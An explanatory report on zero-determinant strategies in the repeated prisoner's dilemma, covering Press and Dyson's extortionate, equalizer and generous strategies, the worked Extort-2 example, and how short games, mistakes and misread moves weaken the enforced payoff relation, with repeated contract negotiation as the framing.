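# Zero-determinant extortion and how to resist it in repeated negotiation

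## The repeated prisoner's dilemma as a model of repeated negotiation

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In the repeated version, the same two players meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier moves. Researchers have applied it to price-fixing firms, arms races and animals that share food, usually to ask how cooperation survives among parties who have reasons to cheat. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson proved that one player can practice what they called extortion, using a simple rule to hold the other to a fixed and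 unequal share of what cooperation yields.

The prisoner's dilemma dates from about 1950. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation asked colleagues to play it many times. John Nash's concept of equilibrium predicted that the players would always defect, but they seemed to become more cooperative as they went on. According to *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018), Nash objected that they were playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma rather than a single one.

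### A single round

Four letters stand for the payoffs, and the numbers are the most common ones in the literature. Each cell gives the row player's payoff.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defection is better in both cases (game theorists say it dominates). The same holds for the other player, so both defect and earn 1 when they could have earned 3. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce this result. Most authors add a second condition, 2R > T + S, so that players can't beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. With the usual numbers, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 per round, compared with 3 for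 steady cooperation.

Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that two players who could sign a binding agreement would agree to cooperate, but that without enforcement each does better by breaking the promise. He also warns that the payoffs must already include everything the players care about. If a player who defects feels guilty or fears the victim's friends, then T is lower than it looks and the game may not be a prisoner's dilemma.

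### Why repetition allows cooperation

Suppose that after each round, a player faces the same partner again with probability δ. The expected length of the game is then 1/(1 − δ) rounds, which is two for δ = 0.5 and ten for δ = 0.9. If the partner plays tit-for-tat (TFT), which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move, steady cooperation earns 3 points a round. Steady defection earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each round after that, which is worse than cooperating when δ exceeds 1/2. A subtler way to cheat is to defect once and then return to cooperating. This gains 2 points now but loses 3 in the next round, when the partner retaliates, so it is better than steady cooperation only if δ is below 2/3. When δ is above 2/3, no way of cheating on TFT does better than steady cooperation.

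The number of rounds has to be uncertain. If both players know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Their choices in the second-to-last round then can't affect what follows, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not ensure that the players benefit equally. According to the folk theorem, a standard result on repeated games, any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce can be an equilibrium outcome, provided that each player gets at least P and the future matters enough. One such pair is three points each. Another arises when one player defects in every second round while the other always cooperates, so that the first averages 4 and the second 1.5, both above the P of 1. Nothing in the rules favours the even split, so the players can bargain over how to divide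 the payoffs.

### Strategies that remember one round

A full strategy specifies a move for every possible history, and there are far too many histories to study one by one. Much of the theory is therefore about memory-one strategies, in which a player's next move depends only on the previous round. The four possible outcomes of a round are CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first. A memory-one strategy consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one after each outcome in that order. All the classical strategies below except "always defect" open with cooperation.

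| Strategy | (CC, CD, DC, DD) | In words | Cooperation with its own copy, rare errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Cooperate whatever happens | 1 |
| Always defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Defect whatever happens | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Copy the partner's last move | 1/2 |
| Generous TFT | (1, q, 1, q) | As TFT, but forgive a defection with probability q | 1 |
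| Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | Keep the last move after earning T or R, otherwise change it | 1 |
| GRIM | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Cooperate until either side defects, then never again | 0 |

The last column is the long-run share of cooperative moves when both players use the strategy and occasionally make the wrong move by mistake. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* gives the values for the five deterministic strategies, and the value for generous TFT follows from the same calculation. Two TFT players do badly because one mistake starts alternating retaliation that only another mistake can stop, and the second mistake is as likely to lead to lasting defection as to lasting cooperation. Two WSLS players recover quickly. The player who defected by mistake earned T and defects again, while the other earned S and switches to defection. Both then earn P and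 switch back to cooperation. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, popularized WSLS under the name Pavlov.

Generous TFT deters defection only if it doesn't forgive too often. A player who defects once against it gains 2 points, then loses 3 in the next round with probability 1 − q. The defection lowers the player's expected score only if 3(1 − q) is more than 2, so q must stay below 1/3.

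### From two strategies to two average payoffs

Let player X use the probabilities p₁ to p₄ and player Y use q₁ to q₄. Suppose X has just cooperated while Y defected. X now cooperates with probability p₂. Y saw the same round from the other side, as DC, and so cooperates with probability q₃. Multiplying gives the chance of each possible next outcome, and doing this for all four starting points fills a table, with X's move first throughout:

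| Last round | next CC | next CD | next DC | next DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p₁q₁ | p₁(1−q₁) | (1−p₁)q₁ | (1−p₁)(1−q₁) |
| CD | p₂q₃ | p₂(1−q₃) | (1−p₂)q₃ | (1−p₂)(1−q₃) |
| DC | p₃q₂ | p₃(1−q₂) | (1−p₃)q₂ | (1−p₃)(1−q₂) |
| DD | p₄q₄ | p₄(1−q₄) | (1−p₄)q₄ | (1−p₄)(1−q₄) |

Mathematicians call such a process a Markov chain: where it goes next depends only on where it is now. Over a long game the shares of rounds spent in the four outcomes settle at values v₁ to v₄ that one more step through the table leaves unchanged. The long-run average payoffs are then

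X: 3v₁ + 0v₂ + 5v₃ + 1v₄  
Y: 3v₁ + 5v₂ + 0v₃ + 1v₄

If all eight probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, there is only one such set of shares, and the opening moves do not matter in the long run. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) still relies on this construction. If some of the probabilities are 0 or 1, the opening moves can matter a great deal. Two error-free TFT players each earn an average of 3 per round if both open with cooperation, 1 if both open with defection, and 2.5 if they open differently, because they then alternate forever.

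The difference between the two players' average payoffs is 5(v₃ − v₂), so, as Akin notes, their earnings differ only if one of them defects on a cooperating partner more often than the other does. The two averages add up to at most 6, and reach 6 only under unbroken mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3. A player who averages more than 3 therefore gains less, compared with mutual cooperation, than the partner loses.

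For example, if X plays the vector (0.8, 0, 0.8, 0), X always defects after the partner defects, and defects one time in five after the partner cooperates. Against a partner who always cooperates, four rounds in five are CC and one is DC, so X averages 3.4 and the partner 2.4. Against a partner who tosses a coin each round, the shares of CC, CD, DC and DD are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and the averages fall to 2.4 for X and 1.9 for the partner.

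Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory gives player Y no scoring advantage against an opponent X who has a fixed memory-one strategy, meaning one that depends only on the previous round. For any long-memory strategy Y uses, some memory-one strategy would have given both players the same average scores. A longer record can still help Y work out what sort of partner X is.

### Reading the game as a series of deals

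The repeated prisoner's dilemma can model a manufacturer and a supplier who renew the same contract every month. They cooperate by keeping to fair terms, with the supplier delivering in full and the manufacturer paying on time. A player defects by taking more than the agreement allows, through short deliveries or late payment. If both defect, the deal is worth nothing to either, and each gets P, the payoff without a deal. A player's surplus is its average payoff minus P, which is what it gains from dealing with this partner at all. Under steady cooperation, each side has a surplus of 2.

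This reading covers only part of what people mean by negotiation. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon separates two problems that states face whatever they negotiate about. They must first agree on one of many possible treaties, and then keep each other to it. In his model, a bargaining phase settles the terms, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma follows as the enforcement phase. On its own, the repeated prisoner's dilemma takes the fair terms as given. But bargaining still happens within it, because a side that occasionally breaks the terms and gets away with it has in effect renegotiated them.

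The model leaves out a good deal:

- The players cannot talk. Neither can make a promise, issue a threat, explain a slip or ask for better terms, and each has to read the other's intentions from moves alone.
- There are only two moves. A negotiator who wants 60 per cent instead of 50 would normally just ask for it, whereas here a larger share can come only from defecting more often.
- Both sides have the same fallback, P, and it never changes. In real bargaining a party with a better alternative can reasonably hold out for more.
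- Nobody can change partners. The nearest thing to walking away is to defect for good, and a player who cooperates in a round when the other defects ends up below P, worse off than with no deal.

Some of these gaps matter less than others, since Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak report that strategies of Press and Dyson's kind also exist when players choose from a continuous range of moves, and in games with more than two players. The players' inability to talk or to leave the game is harder to dismiss for anyone who wants advice on actual negotiations.

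### Being ahead, doing well, and extortion

Earning more than the partner is a different aim from earning a high payoff. A player who always defects never earns less than the partner, but earns only 1 against another player who always defects. TFT had the highest average score in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament without outscoring any opponent in their own match. Akin links the two aims to classical game theory and evolutionary theory. In classical game theory, a player wants the highest absolute payoff and uses the other's payoff only to predict what the other will do. In evolutionary theory, a player's success depends on the comparison with competitors, so a change that brings Y a little and X a lot may count as a loss for Y. The player who gets 1.5 in the 4 to 1.5 split above has to decide which view to take, since 1.5 is a poor share but still better than no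 deal.

In ordinary speech, extortion means getting something by force or open threat. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, contrast this with the implicit form possible in the repeated game, in which a player takes an excessive share of any surplus without making a threat. This report uses the word in the second sense and requires that the player enforce the unequal share. The player who cheats one time in five does not enforce it, because the ratio between the two surpluses depends on what the partner does. That player's surplus is about 1.7 times the partner's when the partner always cooperates and about 1.6 times when the partner tosses a coin. An extortioner in the strict sense fixes the ratio, called the extortion factor (χ), so the partner can change the size of both surpluses but not the proportion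 between them. With a factor of 3, the extortioner gets three points of surplus for every one the partner gets.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski describe the extortioner's play as conditional cooperation with a slight bias in the player's own favour, visible only over many rounds. Honest players also defect at times, by accident or in response to someone else's accident, and anyone who wants to resist extortion has to avoid punishing them for it. An honest partner here means a player who cooperates with cooperators, apart from occasional errors. This is a little looser than the usual idea of a "nice" strategy, which *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) defines as one that is never the first to defect.

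Always cooperate, TFT and generous TFT all fit the definition, because a player who uses one of them and defects by mistake returns to cooperating in the next round if the partner has cooperated. GRIM does not fit, because it defects forever after the first error. WSLS is harder to classify. Two WSLS players recover from a mistake within two rounds, but a WSLS player who defects by mistake against someone who always cooperates earns 5, counts it as a win and keeps defecting until another error occurs. With rare errors on both sides, the WSLS player defects in half of all rounds and averages 4, while the partner averages 1.5. This is the same unequal split as before, although neither player set out to enforce it.

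## How one player can fix the relation between both payoffs

A memory-one player chooses only four probabilities, and both players' long-run average payoffs depend just as much on what the partner does. Press and Dyson showed that some choices of these probabilities still make the two averages satisfy a linear equation, whatever the partner does. They called these zero-determinant (ZD) strategies, after the calculation that led to them.

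X's payoffs are x = (3, 0, 5, 1) and Y's are y = (3, 5, 0, 1), listed in the order CC, CD, DC, DD, with X's move first. Their long-run average payoffs are x̄ and ȳ. A linear equation between these averages has the form αx̄ + βȳ + γ = 0, where α, β and γ are constants.

### The determinant argument

Subtracting 1 from each diagonal entry of the table of transition probabilities gives a new table, M′. The long-run shares v = (v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄) don't change after another step through the original table, so vM′ = 0. Cramer's rule, a formula for solving linear equations, then gives the shares as determinants, which are single numbers computed from square tables. A determinant stays the same when one column is added to another, and it is zero when one column is a multiple of another.

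Take any list f of four numbers, one for each outcome. The long-run average of f is proportional to the determinant of the table that has f in place of the last column of M′. Press and Dyson then add the first column to the second and to the third, which gives

| Last round | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p₁q₁ − 1 | p₁ − 1 | q₁ − 1 | f₁ |
| CD | p₂q₃ | p₂ − 1 | q₃ | f₂ |
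| DC | p₃q₂ | p₃ | q₂ − 1 | f₃ |
| DD | p₄q₄ | p₄ | q₄ | f₄ |

Y's probabilities have dropped out of the second column, so X controls it alone. Call the determinant D(f). Dividing by D(1), the value for a list of ones, turns proportions into averages, so that

αx̄ + βȳ + γ = D(αx + βy + γ) / D(1),

with γ added to each of the four entries. Suppose X picks probabilities for which (p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄) equals αx + βy + γ. The second and fourth columns are then identical, the determinant is zero, and αx̄ + βȳ + γ = 0 for every choice of q₁ to q₄. Y could do the same through the third column.

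As it stands, the argument assumes that Y has a memory-one strategy too. It also fails when D(1) is zero, which happens when the long-run shares depend on the opening moves, as they do between two error-free TFT players.

### A proof without determinants

Akin uses a shorter proof that avoids both problems. He takes it from an appendix to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2018, first published in 2013).

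Consider the probability that X cooperates in a given round. This is the chance that the round ends in CC or CD, which is the average of the list (1, 1, 0, 0) over the possible outcomes. The probability that X cooperates in the following round is the average of (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) over those same outcomes. The change from one round to the next is therefore the average of the difference between the two lists, the adjusted vector

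p̃ = (p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄).

Now add up these changes over n rounds. Everything cancels except the last probability minus the first, and since both lie between 0 and 1, the total lies between −1 and 1. Divide by n and let n grow, and the average change goes to zero:

v₁(p₁ − 1) + v₂(p₂ − 1) + v₃p₃ + v₄p₄ = 0.

In other words, whatever memory-one strategy X uses, over a long game X switches from cooperation to defection as often as from defection to cooperation. If X has chosen p̃ = αx + βy + γ, the left-hand side is αx̄ + βȳ + γ, so this combination of the two averages must be zero.

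The proof does not use Y's strategy. Y may keep a record of every round or change strategy on every move. Doing so alters how often each outcome occurs, but X still cooperates with the same probability after any given outcome. Press and Dyson considered whether Y could escape X's equation by changing strategy faster than the game settles into its long-run shares of outcomes. They found that such a Y produces the same shares as a fixed strategy whose four probabilities are the averages of the ones Y used after each outcome. X's equation holds against every fixed strategy, so it holds against this Y too.

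The cancellation also keeps the expected total of αx + βy + γ within a fixed bound after any number of rounds, as Ueda (2026) shows in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*. The bound holds even if the averages never converge, as when a TFT player meets someone who cooperates and defects in alternating blocks, each three times as long as the last.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund add that the proof works unchanged for games where the two players have different payoffs. That matters for the manufacturer and the supplier, who are unlikely to value a fair contract equally.

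### Baseline payoff, extortion factor and scale

The numbers α, β and γ are awkward to interpret, so most authors rewrite the equation as

x̄ − K = χ(ȳ − K).

K is the baseline payoff, at which the two players earn the same, and χ is the extortion factor. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) lists these two as free parameters of a ZD strategy, together with a third, the normalization factor φ. X enforces the equation by choosing p̃ = φ[(x − K) − χ(y − K)]. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 this means

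p₁ = 1 − φ(χ − 1)(3 − K)  
p₂ = 1 − φ[5χ − (χ − 1)K]  
p₃ = φ[5 + (χ − 1)K]  
p₄ = φ(χ − 1)(K − 1)

Each of p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ has to be a probability, which rules out many equations. If χ is above 1, K must be at most 3 to keep p₁ from exceeding 1, and at least 1 to keep p₄ from being negative. So X can only choose a baseline K between P (1) and R (3).

The factor φ does not appear in the enforced equation. Setting it to zero gives (1, 1, 0, 0), a strategy that Akin calls Repeat because it makes the same move forever. A player with a small positive φ mostly repeats its last move, and it reacts more strongly to the last round as φ increases. These strategies all enforce the same equation, but if the partner also reacts to earlier rounds, φ can affect which of the permitted payoffs the players receive. Press and Dyson advise against the extreme values of φ, which make the players more likely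 to get stuck in an endless duel.

*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) uses κ for the baseline and the inverse of Press and Dyson's χ, so a value of 1/2 there corresponds to a factor of 2 here.

For the usual payoffs there is a quick test. A strategy has the ZD form exactly when

3(1 − p₁) + 2p₃ = 2(1 − p₂) + p₄.

TFT passes, with 2 on both sides. WSLS fails, with 0 on the left and 3 on the right, and so does GRIM, with 0 and 2. The player who cheats one time in five, with the vector (0.8, 0, 0.8, 0), fails narrowly, with 2.2 and 2. If that player cooperated slightly less often after a successful cheat, with p₃ = 0.7 instead of 0.8, the two sides would be equal and the vector would enforce an extortion factor of 11/6 (about 1.83) against every opponent. That small difference between a cheat and an extortioner would be hard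 to detect in a few dozen rounds.

Whether a strategy enforces a relation also depends on the payoffs. Hilbe and colleagues, whose paper contains the short proof, concentrate on the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b. In that game the test becomes p₁ + p₄ = p₂ + p₃, which any strategy that depends only on the partner's last move satisfies. The original cheat passes, and with b = 3 and c = 1 it enforces a factor of 11/7. The same four probabilities can enforce a relation in one game and none in another, so an extortioner has to know what each outcome is worth to both sides.

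### Equalizers

If X lets χ grow while shrinking φ so that their product stays at some fixed value ψ, the equation turns into ȳ = K. X's probabilities become

(1 − ψ(3 − K), 1 − ψ(5 − K), ψK, ψ(K − 1)),

and Y averages K whatever Y does. Such strategies are called equalizers. Press and Dyson wrote that they knew of no earlier recognition of ZD strategies, but Akin points out that Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund had already described this family.

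Ueda derives the equalizer that holds Y's average payoff to 2. With ψ = 1/3, it is (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3). If Y always cooperates, two thirds of the rounds are CC and the rest are DC, so Y averages 2/3 × 3 = 2. If Y always defects, a quarter of the rounds are CD and the rest are DD, so Y averages 5/4 + 3/4 = 2. After any number of rounds n, Y's expected total is within 3 points of 2n. Ueda also simulated a million games in which Y moved at random, and the average stayed within this bound.

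X's own average, however, is 3.67 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. An equalizer gives up all influence over Y's incentives, since Y earns the same whether it cooperates or defects, and lets Y's choices determine X's payoff.

Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explains why X can only set Y's payoff to values from 1 to 3. Y can get at least 1 by always defecting, and gets at most 3 by always cooperating.

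X cannot fix its own payoff in this way. It would need p̃ = αx + γ. The condition p₂ ≤ 1 then requires γ ≤ 0, and p₄ ≥ 0 requires α ≥ −γ, so α cannot be negative. But p₁ ≤ 1 requires 3α ≤ −γ, which gives 3α ≤ −γ ≤ α. The only solution is α = γ = 0, which is the strategy Repeat, and Repeat does not enforce any relation between the payoffs.

Press and Dyson suggest that two players who both understand ZD strategies might agree to set each other's payoff to 3, which each can do by playing (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3). Neither could then gain by defecting, because neither could influence its own score. The strategy's weakness follows from Akin's analysis, in which a partner who faces it gets R whether or not X does. If Y breaks the agreement and always defects, Y still averages 3 while X falls to 0.5. Y therefore has no incentive either to keep the agreement or to break it, and X can protect itself only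 by abandoning the agreed strategy.

### Extortionate strategies and Extort-2

An extortionate strategy sets the baseline to P and the factor above 1. The equation is then x̄ − 1 = χ(ȳ − 1), so X's surplus is χ times Y's. Putting K = 1 into the general formulas gives

(1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4), 0).

The last entry is always zero, so an extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) works through the limits on φ. To keep p₂ from going negative, φ must not exceed 1/(4χ + 1), and to keep p₃ from exceeding 1, it must not exceed 1/(χ + 4). For these payoffs, the first limit is stricter whenever χ is above 1. Some positive φ satisfies it however large χ is, so X can enforce any factor. At χ = 1 and φ = 1/5, the formula gives (1, 0, 1, 0), which is TFT. TFT is the fair member of the family because it holds both players to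 equal average payoffs.

The standard example is Extort-2, with χ = 2. Stewart and Plotkin (2012), in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, entered it in a computer tournament. The largest φ that X can use with this factor is 1/9, and Extort-2 uses half of that, 1/18. Its probabilities follow from how much each kind of round departs from the two-to-one ratio:

| Last round | X's surplus | Y's surplus | X's surplus minus twice Y's | Divided by 18 | Extort-2 cooperates next with probability |
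|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −2 | −1/9 | 1 − 1/9 = 8/9 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −9 | −1/2 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 6 | 1/3 | 0 + 1/3 = 1/3 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

To set its probability of cooperating in the next round, X starts from 1 and subtracts if it has just cooperated, or starts from 0 and adds if it has just defected. X becomes more likely to switch to defection after a round in which Y's surplus is more than half of X's, and more likely to return to cooperation after a round that leaves X too far ahead. Even mutual cooperation counts against Y, because an equal split gives Y twice what the ratio allows. The expected cumulative imbalance never exceeds 18 points in either direction, which is negligible over thousands of rounds but not over twenty.

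Suppose Y always cooperates. Only CC and DC can then occur. X leaves CC with probability 1/9 and returns to it from DC with probability 1/3, so a typical cycle consists of nine rounds of mutual cooperation followed by three in which X defects. The long-run shares are 3/4 and 1/4, and the averages are

X: 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 5 = 3.5  
Y: 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 0 = 2.25

The surpluses are 2.5 and 1.25, a ratio of two to one. Shulman gives a version with φ at its upper limit, which for χ = 2 is (7/9, 0, 2/3, 0). This version retaliates after every round in which Y alone defects, whereas Extort-2 does so half the time. Against an unconditional cooperator, both yield payoffs of 3.5 and 2.25.

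For other factors χ, Press and Dyson find that a fully cooperative Y earns (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ) and X earns (2 + 13χ)/(2 + 3χ). These are the highest average payoffs either player can reach under the enforced equation.

| Extortion factor χ | Share of rounds in DC | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
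| 10 | 0.56 | 4.13 | 1.31 |
| Limit as χ grows | 0.67 | 4.33 | 1 |

When the factor rises from 1 to 2, X gains half a point and Y loses three quarters of a point. When it rises from 5 to 10, X gains less than a fifth of a point, and Y is left with hardly more than it would get without a deal. Press and Dyson conclude that X's greed has a natural limit, since Y needs some reason to cooperate.

### Generous strategies

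Stewart and Plotkin noticed that X can also use the reward for mutual cooperation as the baseline. With K = 3, the equation is easier to read with its signs reversed:

3 − x̄ = χ(3 − ȳ).

Each side of the equation measures a player's shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff. When χ is above 1, X bears more of any shortfall, so either both players average 3 or X earns less than Y. Akin and several others call such players compliers.

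The general formulas give p₁ = 1, so a generous player always continues mutual cooperation. Shulman derives the version that also returns to cooperation at once after defecting on a cooperator:

(1, (χ − 1)/(3χ + 2), 1, 2(χ − 1)/(3χ + 2)).

For χ = 2 the formula gives (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4). This strategy resembles generous TFT, but it forgives a defection twice as often if X also defected in that round. Stewart and Plotkin's tournament included a strategy of this kind called ZDGTFT-2. Shulman could not confirm that its probabilities matched those he had derived, but it enforces the same equation. At χ = 1 the formula again gives TFT, which belongs to both the generous and extortionate families.

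A generous strategy can leave X worse off than no deal at all. Against a partner who always defects, (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) cooperates in two rounds out of nine and averages 0.78, which is below P, while the partner averages 1.89. Their shortfalls from R are 2.22 and 1.11, the two-to-one ratio that the strategy enforces. An extortioner avoids this outcome because its equation never takes its payoff below P.

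### The enforced lines, and what they leave open

If X's average payoff is plotted on the horizontal axis and Y's on the vertical axis, every possible pair of averages lies in a four-sided region with corners at (3, 3) for mutual cooperation, (5, 0) and (0, 5) for one-sided defection, and (1, 1) for mutual defection. The diagonal from (1, 1) to (3, 3) marks equal payoffs. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) paired a WSLS player with many randomly chosen opponents, and the resulting payoff pairs spread over a polygon. With a ZD player in place of the WSLS player, the payoff pairs all lie on a line.

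For Extort-2 the line starts at (1, 1) and rises half a point for every point it moves to the right. It runs below the diagonal, where X scores more than Y, and ends at (3.5, 2.25) on the region's edge. If Y tosses a coin each round, the payoffs fall on the line at about (2.47, 1.74).

The line for the generous strategy with χ = 2 has the same slope but meets the diagonal at the top instead of the bottom. It starts at (0.78, 1.89), where Y always defects, and stays above the diagonal, where Y scores more than X, until it reaches (3, 3). The equalizer that fixes Y's payoff at 2 produces a horizontal line at that height, and TFT produces the diagonal.

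X chooses the line, and Y's behaviour determines where on it their payoffs fall. Extort-2 guarantees that X's surplus is twice Y's, so Y cannot gain without X gaining twice as much, but X's average payoff can be anything from 1 to 3.5. If Y always defects, both earn 1, so both surpluses are zero and the equation still holds. Extort-2 therefore cannot force Y to cooperate or guarantee X any gain.

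The level is equally uncertain when the partner is another ZD player. Each player then enforces a line, and their average payoffs lie where the lines cross. When two Extort-2 players meet, each enforces a surplus twice the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so both average 1. Two players with the generous strategy both average 3. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen therefore describe the baseline as the payoff a player would get against itself.

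## When the control weakens or fails

The equation a ZD player enforces holds exactly only if the game goes on forever and the player makes no mistakes, sees every move correctly and knows what each outcome is worth to both sides. Real negotiations rarely meet any of these conditions. Some violations only make the equation approximate, while others let the partner score higher than the ZD player.

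### Short games

Over a fixed number of rounds, Extort-2 enforces its payoff relation only approximately. Ueda proves that the expected gap between X's total surplus and twice Y's is at most 18 points. Averaged over n rounds, the gap is therefore at most 18/n, or 0.9 after 20 rounds and 0.1 after 180. A gap of 0.9 is large when steady cooperation gives each side a surplus of only 2 per round.

X can expect at most its intended share if it opens with cooperation, and at least that share if it opens with defection. In a 20-round game against a partner who always cooperates, for example, Extort-2's expected surplus is about 1.8 times the partner's if it opens with cooperation and about 2.7 times if it opens with defection.

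X's random choices add further error in any single game. Against the same partner, the standard deviation of the average gap is more than a point after 20 rounds and still about half a point after 180. In a short game, the ratio of the two surpluses can therefore be far from two.

If the game ends at random rather than after a fixed number of rounds, X can enforce the ratio between the expected totals exactly, provided the game is likely enough to continue. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (Ichinose and Masuda, 2018) derives the minimum continuation probability δ, which is the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S). For the usual payoffs, this minimum is 1/2. Equalizers exist at this threshold, but extortionate and generous strategies exist only above it.

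The enforced relation now also depends on the opening move. If p₀ is X's probability of cooperating in the first round, the ZD formulas fix δpᵢ + (1 − δ)p₀ instead of pᵢ. For an extortioner, this sum must be zero after mutual defection, so δp₄ + (1 − δ)p₀ = 0. Neither term can be negative, so p₄ and p₀ must both be zero. An extortioner therefore has to open with defection, whereas a generous player has to open with cooperation.

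A short game rules out small demands, not large ones. Ichinose and Masuda's formula for the smallest enforceable factor gives these values for the usual payoffs:

| Continuation probability δ | Expected rounds | Smallest enforceable χ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 2.88 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.83 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.31 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.03 |

The extortioner may get well ahead by defecting in the first round, and it can reduce that lead only by cooperating later. If the game is likely to end soon, the extortioner cannot reduce the lead enough to guarantee a nearly equal split.

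A factor of 2 needs a δ of at least 7/9, or 4.5 expected rounds. At exactly that value, the only strategy that enforces it opens with defection and then plays (1, 0, 6/7, 0). Against a partner who always cooperates, the averages are 3.5 and 2.25, as in the endless game. Yet this extortioner never breaks off mutual cooperation. Its whole advantage comes from defecting first and sometimes delaying its switch to cooperation, so it looks much like a TFT player that opened with defection.

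### Mistaken and misread moves

X's own mistakes disturb the relation, but the partner's do not, because the proof allows the partner to do anything. An extortioner must never cooperate after mutual defection, but a player who makes a mistake once in a hundred moves will sometimes do so. If X plays Extort-2 without allowing for these mistakes, the strategy narrowly fails the test for the ZD form, because the two sides that should be equal come to 1.03 and 1.01. X can allow for the mistakes in advance and still enforce a line with a factor of 2, but the general formulas then give a baseline of at least 1.09 instead of 1.

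Misreading the partner's move causes a similar problem. In *Extortion under Uncertainty*, Hao, Rong and Zhou (2014) study a game in which each player sees only a signal of the other's move, and the signal is sometimes wrong. They find that X can still enforce a linear relation but can no longer guarantee that it earns at least as much as the partner. In this weaker form of control, which they call weak extortion, any gain for the partner still brings X a larger gain, in a fixed proportion, and the partner must still cooperate fully to get the highest payoff.

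X cannot reliably tell mutual defection from a round in which it exploited a cooperator. To keep the ratio, X must sometimes cooperate after exploiting someone. If it misreads a defection as cooperation, it makes the same concession to a partner who defected.

Hao and colleagues' equations give the amount by which this raises the baseline. Suppose that the expected payoffs, after allowing for errors, are still 5, 3, 1 and 0, and that X wants an extortion factor of 2. The lowest possible baseline is 1.06 if X misreads 1 per cent of moves, 1.33 at 5 per cent and 1.75 at 10 per cent. If the partner scores below the baseline, X falls short of it by twice as much. At 5 per cent, a partner who always defects averages 1.15, while X averages 0.96 and would have done better by defecting too.

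In practice, X can keep its lead even with a higher baseline. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) paired ZD players with a factor of 2 against randomly chosen memory-one partners. Under the usual payoffs, the ZD players still came out ahead most of the time with a baseline halfway between P and R. So a little noise removes the extortioner's guarantee well before it removes the typical advantage.

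*Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors* (Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose, 2021) shows that when the end of the game is uncertain, ZD strategies need a higher continuation probability, δ, as misreading becomes more common. For equalizers and expected payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the paper's formula gives a minimum δ of 0.5 without errors, 0.61 when a player misreads 10 per cent of moves and 0.77 at 20 per cent. Once the error rate reaches 2/7, no equalizer exists for any δ. The range of payoffs that X can impose also shrinks, from 1–3 without errors to about 1.13–2.75 at 10 per cent.

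*Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (2019) shows that, even with observation errors, only ZD strategies and unconditional strategies can enforce a linear relationship between the players' payoffs. An unconditional player cooperates with the same probability in every round, whatever the partner does.

### When one-sided defection is worse than no deal

Extortion also depends on how one-sided defection affects the two players' combined payoff. With the usual numbers, the defector gets 5 and the victim gets 0, for a total of 5, compared with 2 under mutual defection. Because T + S > 2P, the pair can never average less than P each.

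Chen and Fu examine games in which T + S is below 2P, for example with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3. A contract could have this structure if a missed delivery stops the manufacturer's production line but saves the supplier very little. The pair can then do worse than if they had no deal. An extortioner X still enforces a surplus χ times the partner's, so if both surpluses are negative, X loses χ times as much as the partner.

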